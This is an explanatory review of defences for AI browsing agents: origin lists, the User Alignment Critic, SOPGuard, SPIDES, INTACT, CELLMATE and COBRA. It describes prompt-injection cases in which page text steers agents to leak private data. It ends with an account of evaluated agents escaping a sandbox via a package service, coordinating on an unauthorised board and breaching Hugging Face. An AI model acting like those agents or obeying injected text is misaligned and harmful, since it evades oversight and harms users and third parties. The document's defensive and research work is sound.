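- **Read-writable origins** are those where the agent may also click and type.

If a frame's origin is on neither list, the model never receives the frame's contents. This excludes many advertisements and any instructions hidden in them.

The lists can grow during a task. Suppose the agent has read the recipe and now needs the supermarket's site:

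1. The planner, which is the Gemini model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes opening the site.
2. A second model, which does not see untrusted page content, judges whether the site is relevant to the user's task.
3. If it is, Chrome adds the origin to a list and opens the page.

The second model also vets a page that moves to a new origin on its own. The user can share other open pages with the agent as background, but the planner still can't add an origin without approval. A separate rule limits model-written addresses to known, public ones, much as OpenAI's link check does.

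The design is looser than the same-origin policy, because data from any listed origin can go to any read-writable one. If a task involves both the user's webmail and the supermarket, the lists would not stop the agent from typing an email into the supermarket's delivery notes. They do keep the agent away from the user's bank, which the task doesn't involve.

#### The User Alignment Critic

A separate Gemini-based model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal before Chrome carries it out. The critic receives only metadata about the action. If it vetoes the action, it sends the planner the reason, and the planner proposes a different action. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

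The critic never reads the page, so hostile text there cannot influence it directly. The text could still influence it through the planner, which reads the page and produces the proposals that the critic judges. The critic also has less context. It should easily spot a bank transfer during a recipe task, but it would probably have more trouble noticing that the agent had chosen the wrong seller for a product the user wanted.

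#### Fixed rules and model judgements

Chrome also asks for the user's consent at certain steps. The design mixes fixed rules with decisions by models:

| Decision | How Chrome makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent may use an origin | A fixed check against the lists |
| Whether to add an origin to the lists | A model's judgement |
| Whether to open an address the model wrote | A fixed check that the address is public |
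| Whether an action serves the user's goal | The critic's judgement |
| Whether to ask before opening a sensitive site | A fixed list, including banking and medical sites |
| Whether to ask before signing in with a saved password | Chrome asks, and the model has no direct access to the password |
| Whether to ask before a purchase, payment or message | Largely a model's judgement |
| Whether a page is trying to hijack the agent | A classifier's judgement |

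Parker says Chrome "will" ask before it opens a sensitive site, but makes a weaker commitment for purchases and messages, where the agent "will try to pause" first.

The browser enforces the lists, but a second model decides what goes on them. This still helps, because a hijacked planner can't use the bank's site unless the second model also makes a mistake. Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted that it was unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that decision would withstand malicious input.

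#### What has changed since December 2025

Google's first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-writable origins. It limited where the agent could act but did not hide content from other origins. A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome could read frames from other sites, which is consistent with that design. Google released the agent's "auto browse" mode in late January 2026, during the researchers' tests.

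In August, Berschadski (2026) confirmed in *Future Mode Part 2* that Google's approach still included the critic, the limits on origins and the requests for approval. By then, Chrome's history marked background pages the agent had visited, and companies could apply their data-protection rules to the agent, which cannot open or export anything the employee isn't authorised to. The post describes a limit to relevant origins but doesn't mention a separate read-only list.

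It remains uncertain whether Chrome now hides unrelated frames from its agent, because the browser's source code shows what Google's engineers can turn on but not what they have turned on for users. Chromium (2025) runs the check on moves between origins only when a feature flag is on. Other switches determine whether a server or the user confirms a new origin, and one makes the browser record the server's answer without acting on it.

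### SOPBench: how often agents carry data across

Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents move data between origins without permission. The data comes from ten kinds of site: online shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, private messages, recruitment portals, shared documents, health insurers and pharmacies. The five destinations are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, which gives 50 combinations. Nearly all the pages are imitations filled with invented personal data, so the tests exposed no real users.

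In a typical run, the user first asks the agent to do a task involving private information on the source page, such as checking an order, and then an ordinary task on the destination page, such as replying to a post. An attacker has placed text on the destination page to make the agent reveal what it saw earlier. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

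The researchers tested five browsers: Comet, Atlas, the open-source BrowserOS, and two older research systems, VisualWebArena and SeeAct. Together, they used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers ran the open-source systems 100 times for each combination. They ran Comet and Atlas only three times for each, because someone had to operate them by hand, so those two browsers' results for any single combination mean little. But Atlas had violations in 99 of its 150 runs overall, which is enough to show a clear problem.

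The success rates varied widely with the destination. When BrowserOS ran on GPT-5.4, hand-written attacks succeeded in 3% to 42% of runs on Reddit, depending on the source of the data, and in 81% to 100% on Google Forms. This may be because an attacker can write the whole form, and filling in fields is a normal task for an agent. When another model repeatedly revised the attack text, the success rate on Reddit rose to between 31% and 73%.

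In all these runs, the private data was already in the agent's history. An agent that began each task with an empty history would have had nothing to leak, but it also could not have carried a delivery address from one site to another when the user wanted it to.

#### Violations without an attacker

Agents can also move data across origins by accident. In one test, a page from X, GitHub or Google Forms contained a frame showing the user's email, insurance or airline account. The user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and type the summary into a text box. The agent included the private data every time, with all three models tested.

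That 100% rate comes from an unusual setup. The user asked for a summary of everything on the page, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner observe that modern sites generally keep secret information out of frames on other sites. Wang and colleagues saw no violations when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither page contained an attack.

### SOPGuard: labels that follow the data

Chrome's lists limit which sites take part in a task. SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, instead allows the agent to visit any site and checks each transfer between them:

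1. **Labelling.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database along with the page's origin.
2. **Propagation.** When the model produces a response, SOPGuard asks it to identify any new pieces of information and the stored entries from which each one came. Each new piece receives the origins of all those entries.
3. **Detection.** Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard finds the origins attached to the text and compares them with the page's origin.
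4. **Confirmation.** If any of them differs, SOPGuard pauses and shows a warning that names the origins involved. The user can approve or deny the transfer.

If a text x comes from stored items d₁ to dₙ, its set of origins is O(x) = O(d₁) ∪ … ∪ O(dₙ). SOPGuard interrupts if O(x) contains any origin other than the destination's. Text that the model writes without using any stored item has no origins, so it passes.

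On SOPBench, SOPGuard cut the violation rate to 0.00, with or without an attack. Tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer. BrowserOS completed about as many tasks with SOPGuard as without it on four benchmarks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Each comparison used only five runs, so it could have missed a small drop in task completion.

The researchers also tried five detectors that look for injected text on the destination page. None had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. WebSentinel, for example, missed at most 1% of the attacks but flagged between 6% and 44% of harmless pages, depending on the site.

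#### Whether labels survive a paraphrase

Agents often change data before passing it on. Suppose an agent reads three medical bills and calculates an average of £212. That figure appears on none of the bills, so a filter that searched outgoing text for text copied from them would miss it. SOPGuard can catch it if the model correctly reports that the average came from the bills.

A simpler method would label every new text with the origins of everything in the agent's history. It would never lose a label, but a user who had checked their email earlier would get a warning before every comment on GitHub. Wang and colleagues rejected this method because it would cause too many false alarms. Relying on the model avoids most of them, but it makes the labels depend on the model's judgement.

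To measure the labels' accuracy, the researchers had the agent read pages from two to ten origins and derive three results in succession, some from earlier results. Human annotators worked out the correct origins. The score was the number of origins in both the correct set and SOPGuard's set, divided by the number in either. If the correct origins were a bank and a shop and SOPGuard recorded only the bank, the score would be 0.5.

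GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 regardless of the number of origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins. Capable models therefore usually preserve labels when data is reworded, but Wang and colleagues warn that weaker models may not label data reliably enough.

Some labelling errors are harmless. If SOPGuard omits the shop's label but includes the bank's, it will still warn before the agent posts the data on Reddit. An error causes a leak when the remaining labels all match the destination, or when no label remains.

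An attacker can try to cause such errors, because the model that assigns the labels may also read the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues tested this in 100 cases. Hand-written attempts hardly changed the violation rate, and automatically refined ones raised it slightly after many more tries. The attacker has to mislead the model twice, first about what to write and then about where the information came from. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible.

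#### How much depends on the user

Wang and colleagues do not count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it. The 0.00 result therefore shows that SOPGuard interrupted the leaks in the benchmark, but it does not measure how many of them real users would have allowed.

People may find the choice hard. A user who has asked the agent to send a friend their flight time expects data to go from the airline to Discord, and would see the same warning naming those two sites if the agent were about to send a passport number. Claude Code's users grew tired of its permission prompts, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research showing that people don't reliably notice or act on security warnings.

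SOPGuard rarely requests approval. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an October test on 28 linked imitation websites, with an average of 0.22 approvals per completed task. Some requests were unnecessary. In one task, the agent had to check a discount on a speaker by looking up its regular price on another site. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, although only the product's name passed between the sites.

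### Attacks that stay on one site

The same study found a larger gap in SOPGuard, which checks only data that crosses from one origin to another. Many attacks don't need to move data between origins. In one case, a private message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Both pages had the same origin, so SOPGuard gave no warning, and the address became public in all 25 runs. SOPGuard also doesn't detect harmful actions that move no data between sites.

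Zverev and colleagues assumed a worst case in which the attacker controls the model's output once the model has read hostile instructions. Under that assumption, between 53.2% and 73.2% of their 56 attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SOPGuard reduced the success rate of attacks by instruction from 97.6% to 59.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 58.0% to 54.8% with Claude Opus 5.5.

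The two benchmarks measure different things, so these figures don't contradict the 0.00 result. Nearly half of the 56 attacks stayed within one origin, and half aimed to make the agent do something harmful rather than leak data. Wang and colleagues never claimed to stop either kind. Still, the results show that a browser with SOPGuard would need other protection. Zverev and colleagues built the 56-attack benchmark themselves and were promoting a competing system, SPIDES.

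#### Labels written by the website

In SPIDES, the operator of a site the user trusts labels each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read any private data. A shop might label its prices as trusted, its customers' reviews as untrusted, and a saved payment card as readable only by the user and the shop.

Software outside the model hides untrusted and private text behind placeholders. The agent can ask a second model, which has no tools, to process the hidden text, or it can reveal the text to itself. Once the agent reveals a review, SPIDES treats all the agent's later decisions as potentially influenced by that review. The user must then approve clicks on trusted sites, where they may have an account. In the social network case, SPIDES blocked all 25 disclosures because the agent could not save the changed profile after reading the hostile message.

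No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models tested, and SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks. It also needed more user approvals, at 1.84 per completed task. The approval counts and attack results both assume an ideal user who can always tell a safe request from a dangerous one.

The main obstacle is getting websites to write the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. But a missing label can leave private data unprotected, because SPIDES treats unmarked content on a trusted site as trustworthy and public.

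### Content that carries the wrong origin

Chrome's lists and SOPGuard both rely on the browser to identify where content came from. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) found that the browser often fails to do this. Many sites load scripts from advertisers and other outside companies. When such a script adds a button or a paragraph directly to the page, instead of to a separate frame, the browser gives the addition the page's origin.

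Iqbal loaded the front pages of 1,270 popular websites and recorded which script had created or changed each element. On average, third parties accounted for 22.7% of a page's elements, but the browser's usual method attributed only 10% of the elements to them. Across all the pages, it attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. It missed a larger share of the elements that matter to an agent, including 90.3% of the third-party elements that accept text.

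Iqbal points out that Chrome's plan to hide unrelated frames would not catch this material. SOPGuard would probably miss it too. If an advertiser's script added a form to a shop's page, the form would carry the shop's origin, and the agent could type the user's order history into it without a warning.

#### INTACT: one element at a time

Iqbal's proposed system, INTACT, relies on what each element is and who created it, regardless of what its text says. It works in four steps:

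1. As the page loads, INTACT records which company's script created or changed each element.
2. It combines this record with a description of what each element can do, such as follow a link or accept text. Iqbal calls the resulting map of the page GENTREE.
3. A model narrows the page down to the relevant part. It then considers that part one element at a time, and decides whether the task requires a click, some typing or a selection there. It sees the user's request and a list of earlier operations, but no text from other elements.
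4. Ordinary software carries out each step only if the element supports it, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

In one of Iqbal's examples, a user asks an agent to open Insurer A's quote on a comparison site. A promotional note elsewhere on the page tells AI assistants to open Insurer B's quote instead. A conventional agent, which read the whole page at once, opened B's quote. INTACT's model also read the note, but at that point it could act only on the note, which had nothing to click.

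Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages with attacks added, and told the model to behave as if it were already compromised. A conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led to a proposed step, which would at most have triggered a request for the user's consent. Nearly all of these steps involved the attacker's own button or text field, such as a "Continue" button that looked like part of the task. INTACT never copied another element's data into the attacker's field, though in one case it guessed the first word.

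Ordinary tasks would rarely trigger a consent request. On 979 of the 1,091 pages, the plan for the user's task involved no third-party element. On just over half of the other 112 pages, the plan involved answering a cookie notice or similar dialog.

#### Costs and limits

INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, because it made 55 calls to the model instead of one. Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. INTACT also roughly doubled the cost per task, to less than half a cent.

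It also can't compare values in different elements, so it would struggle to find the cheapest of several flights. In 3.7% of cases, a model acting as judge found that only the conventional plan suited the task. This figure is a rough guide to how many tasks would fail, because the judge assessed only the elements each plan had selected and nobody carried out the plans.

INTACT's recording also runs alongside the page's scripts, which could tamper with it. Iqbal suggests moving the recording into the browser to prevent this. INTACT trusts whatever the site's servers and scripts deliver, which can include a customer's review or a stranger's comment. It still processes such text in isolation, but it wouldn't ask the user before following a link in it. Iqbal also leaves out attacks that span several pages, which SOPGuard addresses.

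## CELLMATE: permitting particular actions on a website

Rules based on origins can't let an agent read webmail but stop it from deleting messages, because both actions happen on the same site. CELLMATE, which Meng and colleagues first published in December 2025, is a browser extension that allows or blocks individual actions within a site, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order. It relies on a description of each website that lists which network requests perform which actions.

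### Why rules about clicks fail

A browsing agent clicks, types and scrolls, but restricting those actions directly would do little to control their effects. For example, a rule could allow clicks only at the screen coordinates (246, 1023), but what is at that point depends on the website, the state of the page and the resolution of the screen. The same click can open an email or delete it.

Restricting which addresses the agent opens is not enough either. Meng and colleagues discuss a 2025 demonstration against OpenAI's Operator in which a user asked the agent to investigate a problem reported on GitHub. Text in the report directed the agent to Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was logged in, to collect the user's private email address and pass it to an attacker. When the researchers added a check to an agent's navigation tool to block visits to unrelated sites, the agent reached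 Hacker News another way. They concluded that nobody could list every sequence of actions that leads to a given page.

CELLMATE checks the HTTP requests that browsers send to websites to get pages and submit changes. Its extension runs inside the browser, so it can read requests before the browser encrypts them. Clicking a "Delete" button sends a different request from opening a message, no matter how the agent reaches the button. AgentBouncer also inspects requests, but it uses a model to judge unfamiliar ones, whereas CELLMATE looks requests up in a table.

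### From a map of the site to a decision

The first phase happens before anyone gives the agent a task. The website's developers publish an agent sitemap, a file that matches requests to named actions. Each entry specifies a request's method and address, and sometimes its contents, and adds a description in plain words. The developers also write rules that allow an action, refuse it, or allow it under a condition. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with part of a map for Amazon:

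| Request | Named action | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| GET, for the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST, to the cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
| POST, to the last step of checkout | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is within a limit |

The rules refer only to the names, so when a site changes one of its addresses, its developers can update the map without changing the rules. Company administrators and trusted outside groups can also write rules.

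The second phase begins when the user describes a task. A language model lists the websites that the task mentions. For each site, it receives the task and the site's rules, chooses the smallest set of rules that the task requires, and fills in any values, such as a spending limit. The model receives no other web content at this stage, so text planted in a page cannot influence its choice. The user reviews the rules in a dialog, changes them if necessary and confirms them. The rules then stay fixed until the user changes them.

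In the third phase, the extension compiles the chosen rules into a lookup table and checks every HTTP request in the agent's browser session against it. It blocks sites the task doesn't involve, except for outside addresses that a site's developers have listed as necessary, such as the servers that hold Amazon's product pictures.

### A 50-dollar limit

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy red sneakers on Amazon for less than 50 dollars. The model identifies amazon.com, selects the rules for viewing and updating the cart, and adds the purchase rule with a limit of 50. The agent finds a pair for 49 dollars and puts it in the cart. When it clicks the button to place the order, this happens:

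1. The browser prepares a POST request, which the extension recognises as PlaceOrder.
2. The rule needs the total, but Amazon's order request doesn't include it. The sitemap therefore specifies where the total appears on the checkout page, and the extension has already copied it from there.
3. The extension compares the two numbers. Since 49 is no more than 50, it lets the request through.

If an injected instruction told the agent to change the delivery address, and the map listed that action, the extension would block the request because no rule chosen for the task permits it.

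The limit applies to each order separately, so a hijacked agent could fill a second cart with 49 dollars' worth of goods and check out again. Each order would pass, and the user would have spent 98 dollars. To close this gap, CELLMATE can count matching requests and refuse any beyond a maximum that the user or an administrator sets:

| Order | Total | With the limit alone | With the limit and a maximum of one order |
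|---|---|---|---|
| First | $49 | Allowed | Allowed, and the count rises to 1 |
| Second | $49 | Allowed | Refused, because the count has reached 1 |

The counter is optional, so someone has to remember to add it. It also counts requests rather than completed purchases, so an order the shop rejected, perhaps because of an expired card, could use up the allowance.

The total shown on a page can also be out of date. If the agent raised the quantity from one pair to two and checked out immediately, the page might still show $49 when the real total was $98. Amazon disables its checkout button until the new total appears. For sites that don't, Meng and colleagues added a small program that slows the agent down between actions that change something.

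The rule limits only the price, so a hijacked agent could still spend 49 dollars on the wrong thing.

### Tests on GitLab and Reddit

WASP is a benchmark that tests browsing agents against 21 attacker goals on Reddit and the code-management service GitLab. When Meng and colleagues ran its prepared attacks without any added defence, fewer than 17% succeeded against OpenAI's o1, and fewer than 7% succeeded against the other models. The attacks were therefore too weak to test CELLMATE, because a low success rate with CELLMATE running could have been due to the models.

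The researchers instead assumed that an attacker had already taken over the agent completely. For each of WASP's 12 GitLab goals, they wrote a script that carried out the attacker's steps directly in the browser. The goals included deleting a project, adding the attacker as a collaborator and creating a deploy token, a credential for reaching a project from outside. They had built the GitLab map by hand, and it covered 51 kinds of request.

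The user's tasks in the test were WASP's two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue (a reported problem) and upvoting one. The model correctly chose rules for reading and writing issues, and CELLMATE then blocked all 12 attacks.

This is good evidence that the enforcement works, since the result did not depend on a model resisting the attacks. However, all 12 goals needed actions that the chosen rules did not allow. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit goals, which mostly involve phishing or harassment, because the agent achieves them by posting an ordinary comment in which only the wording is harmful. They also didn't measure how many everyday tasks an agent can finish with CELLMATE on.

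*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) covered both sites in October. Its system, COBRA, fixes a branching plan before the agent reads any page and filters requests with a modified version of CELLMATE's software. When the filter had only a list of permitted hosts, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded, all 14 on the site where the user's task was. With CELLMATE's maps of GitLab and Reddit, none succeeded, and the agent still completed all the ordinary tasks. The filter could not stop two further attacks, which depended on the meaning of text the agent was allowed to post.

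The comparison shows how much the maps add to a list of permitted hosts, which is usually all a network firewall has. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both papers.

#### Delay

Meng and colleagues timed 30 runs of a script that opened 11 GitLab pages in succession. Without CELLMATE, the script took 13.93 seconds. A map with 100 entries added 7.25% to that time, one with 200 added 10.1%, and one with 300 added 15%. GitLab documents about 190 functions for outside programs, so a realistic map might have around 200 entries. At that size, the delay was roughly an eighth of a second per page. An agent usually waits much longer than that for its model to choose the next action.

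### How well models choose the rules

The security of a task depends on the rules the model selects for it. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, on 209 tasks involving shops, travel sites and sites for managing code. Each model chose exactly the right rules for more than 94% of the tasks in every category.

Filling in the values was harder. Of the 32 shopping tasks that needed a value such as a price limit or a quantity, Claude Opus 4.5 got both the rules and the values right in 31, GPT-5.1 in 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26. Models often missed values that the user had only implied. For example, when asked to add a hair dryer to the cart and then change the quantity to three, they tended to leave out the initial quantity of one.

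Some mistakes in selecting rules make the agent less useful. For a task to create and then rename a board on the fashion site Shein, a model selected the rule for creating a board but not the one for renaming it, so CELLMATE would have blocked the renaming. Other mistakes weaken the protection. For a task to create a project on GitHub, a model might also permit optional steps that the user hadn't mentioned. The accuracy figures count both kinds of mistake equally, although only the second helps an attacker.

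The tasks were also tidier than many real requests. The researchers rewrote them to mention the site naturally and include realistic conditions, such as a spending limit. They also wrote the rules themselves, and real websites might describe their rules less clearly, which would make the choice harder. Newer models, however, would probably make fewer mistakes.

### What the user and the browser have to supply

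CELLMATE requires the user to name the website. It accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but gives the agent no access for "purchase a coffee maker". This is safer than letting a model guess the site. Given a task about the product page of a Sony television, models often added sony.com, though the user had named no site. But the requirement rules out some of the tasks people might most want an agent for, such as finding the cheapest seller. Chrome's agent is more flexible here, because its lists of origins can grow during a task.

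The user also has to spell out every step and avoid pasting in instructions from an untrusted source. A task like "follow the commands on this page" would undermine the protection by letting the page's author decide what the agent needs to do. CELLMATE currently handles only single requests, not a conversation in which the user adds to the task.

The remaining assumptions concern the browser. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent stays within web pages and can't change the browser's settings, open local files or use developer tools. They also assume that no other extension intercepts requests, because two extensions could conflict over the same request. A company can enforce this second assumption through Chrome's administrator settings, but it is less realistic on a home computer, where many people run an ad blocker that also intercepts requests.

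An operator who wanted a stronger guarantee could build the checks into the browser or put them in a proxy outside it. Meng and colleagues chose an extension because it is easy to install. A modified browser needs constant maintenance, and they say checks outside the browser are typically coarser and may interfere with other programs' traffic.

### Harm through permitted actions

CELLMATE checks what a request does, but Zverev and colleagues point out that it does not track whether untrusted or confidential content influenced a request that the rules allow. In the GitLab test, the rules let the agent read and write issues. If the user had access to a confidential issue, an injected instruction could make the agent copy the issue's text into a public comment using only permitted requests. Meng and colleagues say that such attacks are outside CELLMATE's scope and need narrower rules or other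 defences.

Zingrillo and colleagues also object that CELLMATE's rules apply to the whole task, although a task may need a permission at one stage and not at the next. An agent diverted by a hostile review can therefore still use permissions meant for another part of the task. COBRA withdraws permissions as the agent moves through its plan, but the plan has to anticipate what the agent will find. When Claude Sonnet 5 planned and acted within COBRA, it completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, compared with 51.0% when it worked freely.

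CELLMATE also doesn't check messages sent through WebSockets, which are connections that a browser and a website keep open so that either can send data at any time. Many sites use them for live updates. Each site encodes the messages in its own way, so Meng and colleagues left the problem for later work. If a site saves changes through a WebSocket, the agent could alter something without sending a request that the extension would recognise.

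### Whether websites will write the maps

Sites don't have to publish a map, and where one is missing or incomplete, CELLMATE falls back on whatever protection already exists. Meng and colleagues expect developers to take part because they want to protect their users and already know which requests their software handles. They estimate that writing a map takes about as much work as writing documentation for outside programmers. They note that developers already write similar security rules, such as a Content Security Policy (CSP), which limits where the browser may load a site's scripts and other content from.

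CSP's record is discouraging. *Security*, a chapter in HTTP Archive's 2025 survey of the web, found CSP policies on only 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Of the policies that restrict scripts, 92% included "unsafe-inline", a setting that generally lets any script written directly into the page run and so removes much of the protection. Only 3.7% of sites used Permissions-Policy, a later standard for switching off browser features such as the camera.

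Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* suggests why. The company, which sells CSP monitoring tools and so has an interest in the matter, examined 819,002 popular sites in June 2026. It found that protections spread quickly when hosting and network companies could turn them on by default, and stalled when each site had to maintain its own. To remove "unsafe-inline", for example, developers have to know every script their pages run, and a wrong guess can break the site.

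A sitemap requires the same kind of knowledge and upkeep. In the Amazon example, the map takes the total from the fourth item in a list on the checkout page, so an extra line for a gift card could make the extension read the wrong number. Meng and colleagues recommend attaching a permanent label to the total instead. A faulty map would also be easy to overlook, because it would affect agents but not people using the site.

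HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, is the main success among these standards. In 2025, 97.3% of home pages used it on mobile devices. HTTP Archive attributes this partly to browsers, which try HTTPS first and often warn users when a site lacks it. Browser makers could presumably put similar pressure on sites by limiting what agents may do on those without a map. Hosting companies couldn't supply the maps by default, because each map depends on the site's own software. The makers of popular web frameworks might be able to generate them, since many sites built with the same framework handle requests in similar ways.

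#### Maps written by others, or none at all

Meng and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could maintain the maps, as volunteers maintain EasyList for ad blockers. A company could write maps for the few sites its employees use most. This seems the most likely way for CELLMATE to come into use soon, because it doesn't require the sites to do anything.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler, MESA, that explores a site and drafts a map. Without human corrections, the drafts contained everything needed for 18 of 26 Reddit tasks and for 18 of 25 tasks on other websites. Someone would still have to review each draft and update it as the site changed.

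Other researchers prefer not to depend on maps. Iqbal designed INTACT to work without help from websites, citing the slow and incomplete adoption of CSP. Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, argue that maps made by hand cannot cover the web's many smaller sites. Their system works out limits from the structure of each page, using a model to decide whether the user's task requires each button, link or field. For each decision, the model is given only the task, the element's own text and the chain of elements that contain it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page cannot affect the result.

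In its main tests, Prismata reduced the average success rate of attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. It works on existing sites, but it relies on a model to infer what a button does from its label and surroundings, whereas CELLMATE's maps come from people who know what the button does.

Website owners may not want to help. Zingrillo and colleagues note that some depend on advertising revenue from human visitors, and that others may prefer not to expose their sites' functions to agents at all.

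## What OpenAI changed after its research sandbox failed in July 2026

AI companies also run agents inside their own research systems, where they train and test new models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident shows that staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach and had several chances to stop the agents.

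### One permitted service

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. The sandboxes used for this test had no direct internet access.

Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them get packages from one internal service, Artifactory. The service could download packages from the internet, so the sandboxes never had to contact public sites themselves. Claude Code's sandbox similarly sends all outbound traffic through a proxy.

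OpenAI restricted some other research tasks less. It allowed access to web pages through a centrally controlled cache, and the strictness of the rules varied by task.

### From the first signs to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool detects scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run but advise that the run need not stop |
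| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the package service crashes, and takes the service offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual account activity at OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the evaluation |
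| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI had much of the information it needed by the end of June. One team had seen the message board in May, and the staff who handled the June 27 alert had also found agents using it. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They treated the crash as a break-in to one piece of software. Staff closed the weaknesses they knew of, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and agents were on the internet again by July 8.

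The alert on July 19 concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. It was not directly related to the Hugging Face intrusion, which had ended six days earlier. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

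Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had stopped all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. It then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

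### The safeguards that were not running

OpenAI had deliberately run the ExploitGym agents without several safeguards available in its products, to measure the most that its models could do. These were classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests before they reach the model, standing instructions in Codex to stay within bounds, and an optional "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks risky actions before they run.

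Another gap, in monitoring, was less deliberate. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated them on internal use of its most advanced models and on its leading training runs. They did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

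OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the estimate doesn't show how well it would catch unfamiliar activity. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and the run continued after the June 27 alarm, two weeks before the breach.

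OpenAI also later tested the safeguards that had been missing. In preliminary experiments, the auto-review model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Giving the models the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

### Stronger walls and a rule for pausing

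In August, OpenAI set out new requirements for research on its most capable models. Code that a model writes, and any software that could be compromised while processing the model's output, must run in a more strongly isolated sandbox. For high-risk work, the sandbox must be a virtual machine with two independent sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the larger group of machines it runs on.

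OpenAI designed the network so that taking over one sandbox, or one service that supports it, does not by itself open a path to the internet. Other controls are supposed to stop a compromised program from rewriting its own network rules. OpenAI also removed Artifactory from this research environment. It began using its own models to attack the barriers continuously, because later changes to the system can reopen closed gaps.

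The new monitoring works in stages:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after it finds concerning activity.
4. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

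The fourth step reverses the June 27 default. It still depends on people, and a run could continue for about an hour if both steps took their full allotted time. OpenAI said it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. The company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold.

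### A second failure in September

On September 20, soon after OpenAI introduced the new rules, a model in training got online because of a misconfigured server. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

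OpenAI had become much better at detecting failures since July, when it took more than a week to notice that its agents had entered another company's systems. Its ability to stop a run had improved much less. The failure also suggests that a single mistake could still give agents internet access, which the August design was supposed to prevent.

OpenAI paused its leading training runs for 11 days. On September 28, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run.

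In October, OpenAI went further and cut live web access from all training of its most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). The models now search and browse a stored copy of the web. OpenAI says complete isolation is not yet possible because the tests need some outside connections to run and to let staff watch them. Two weeks before OpenAI's change, Anthropic had cut live internet access for its internal evaluations.

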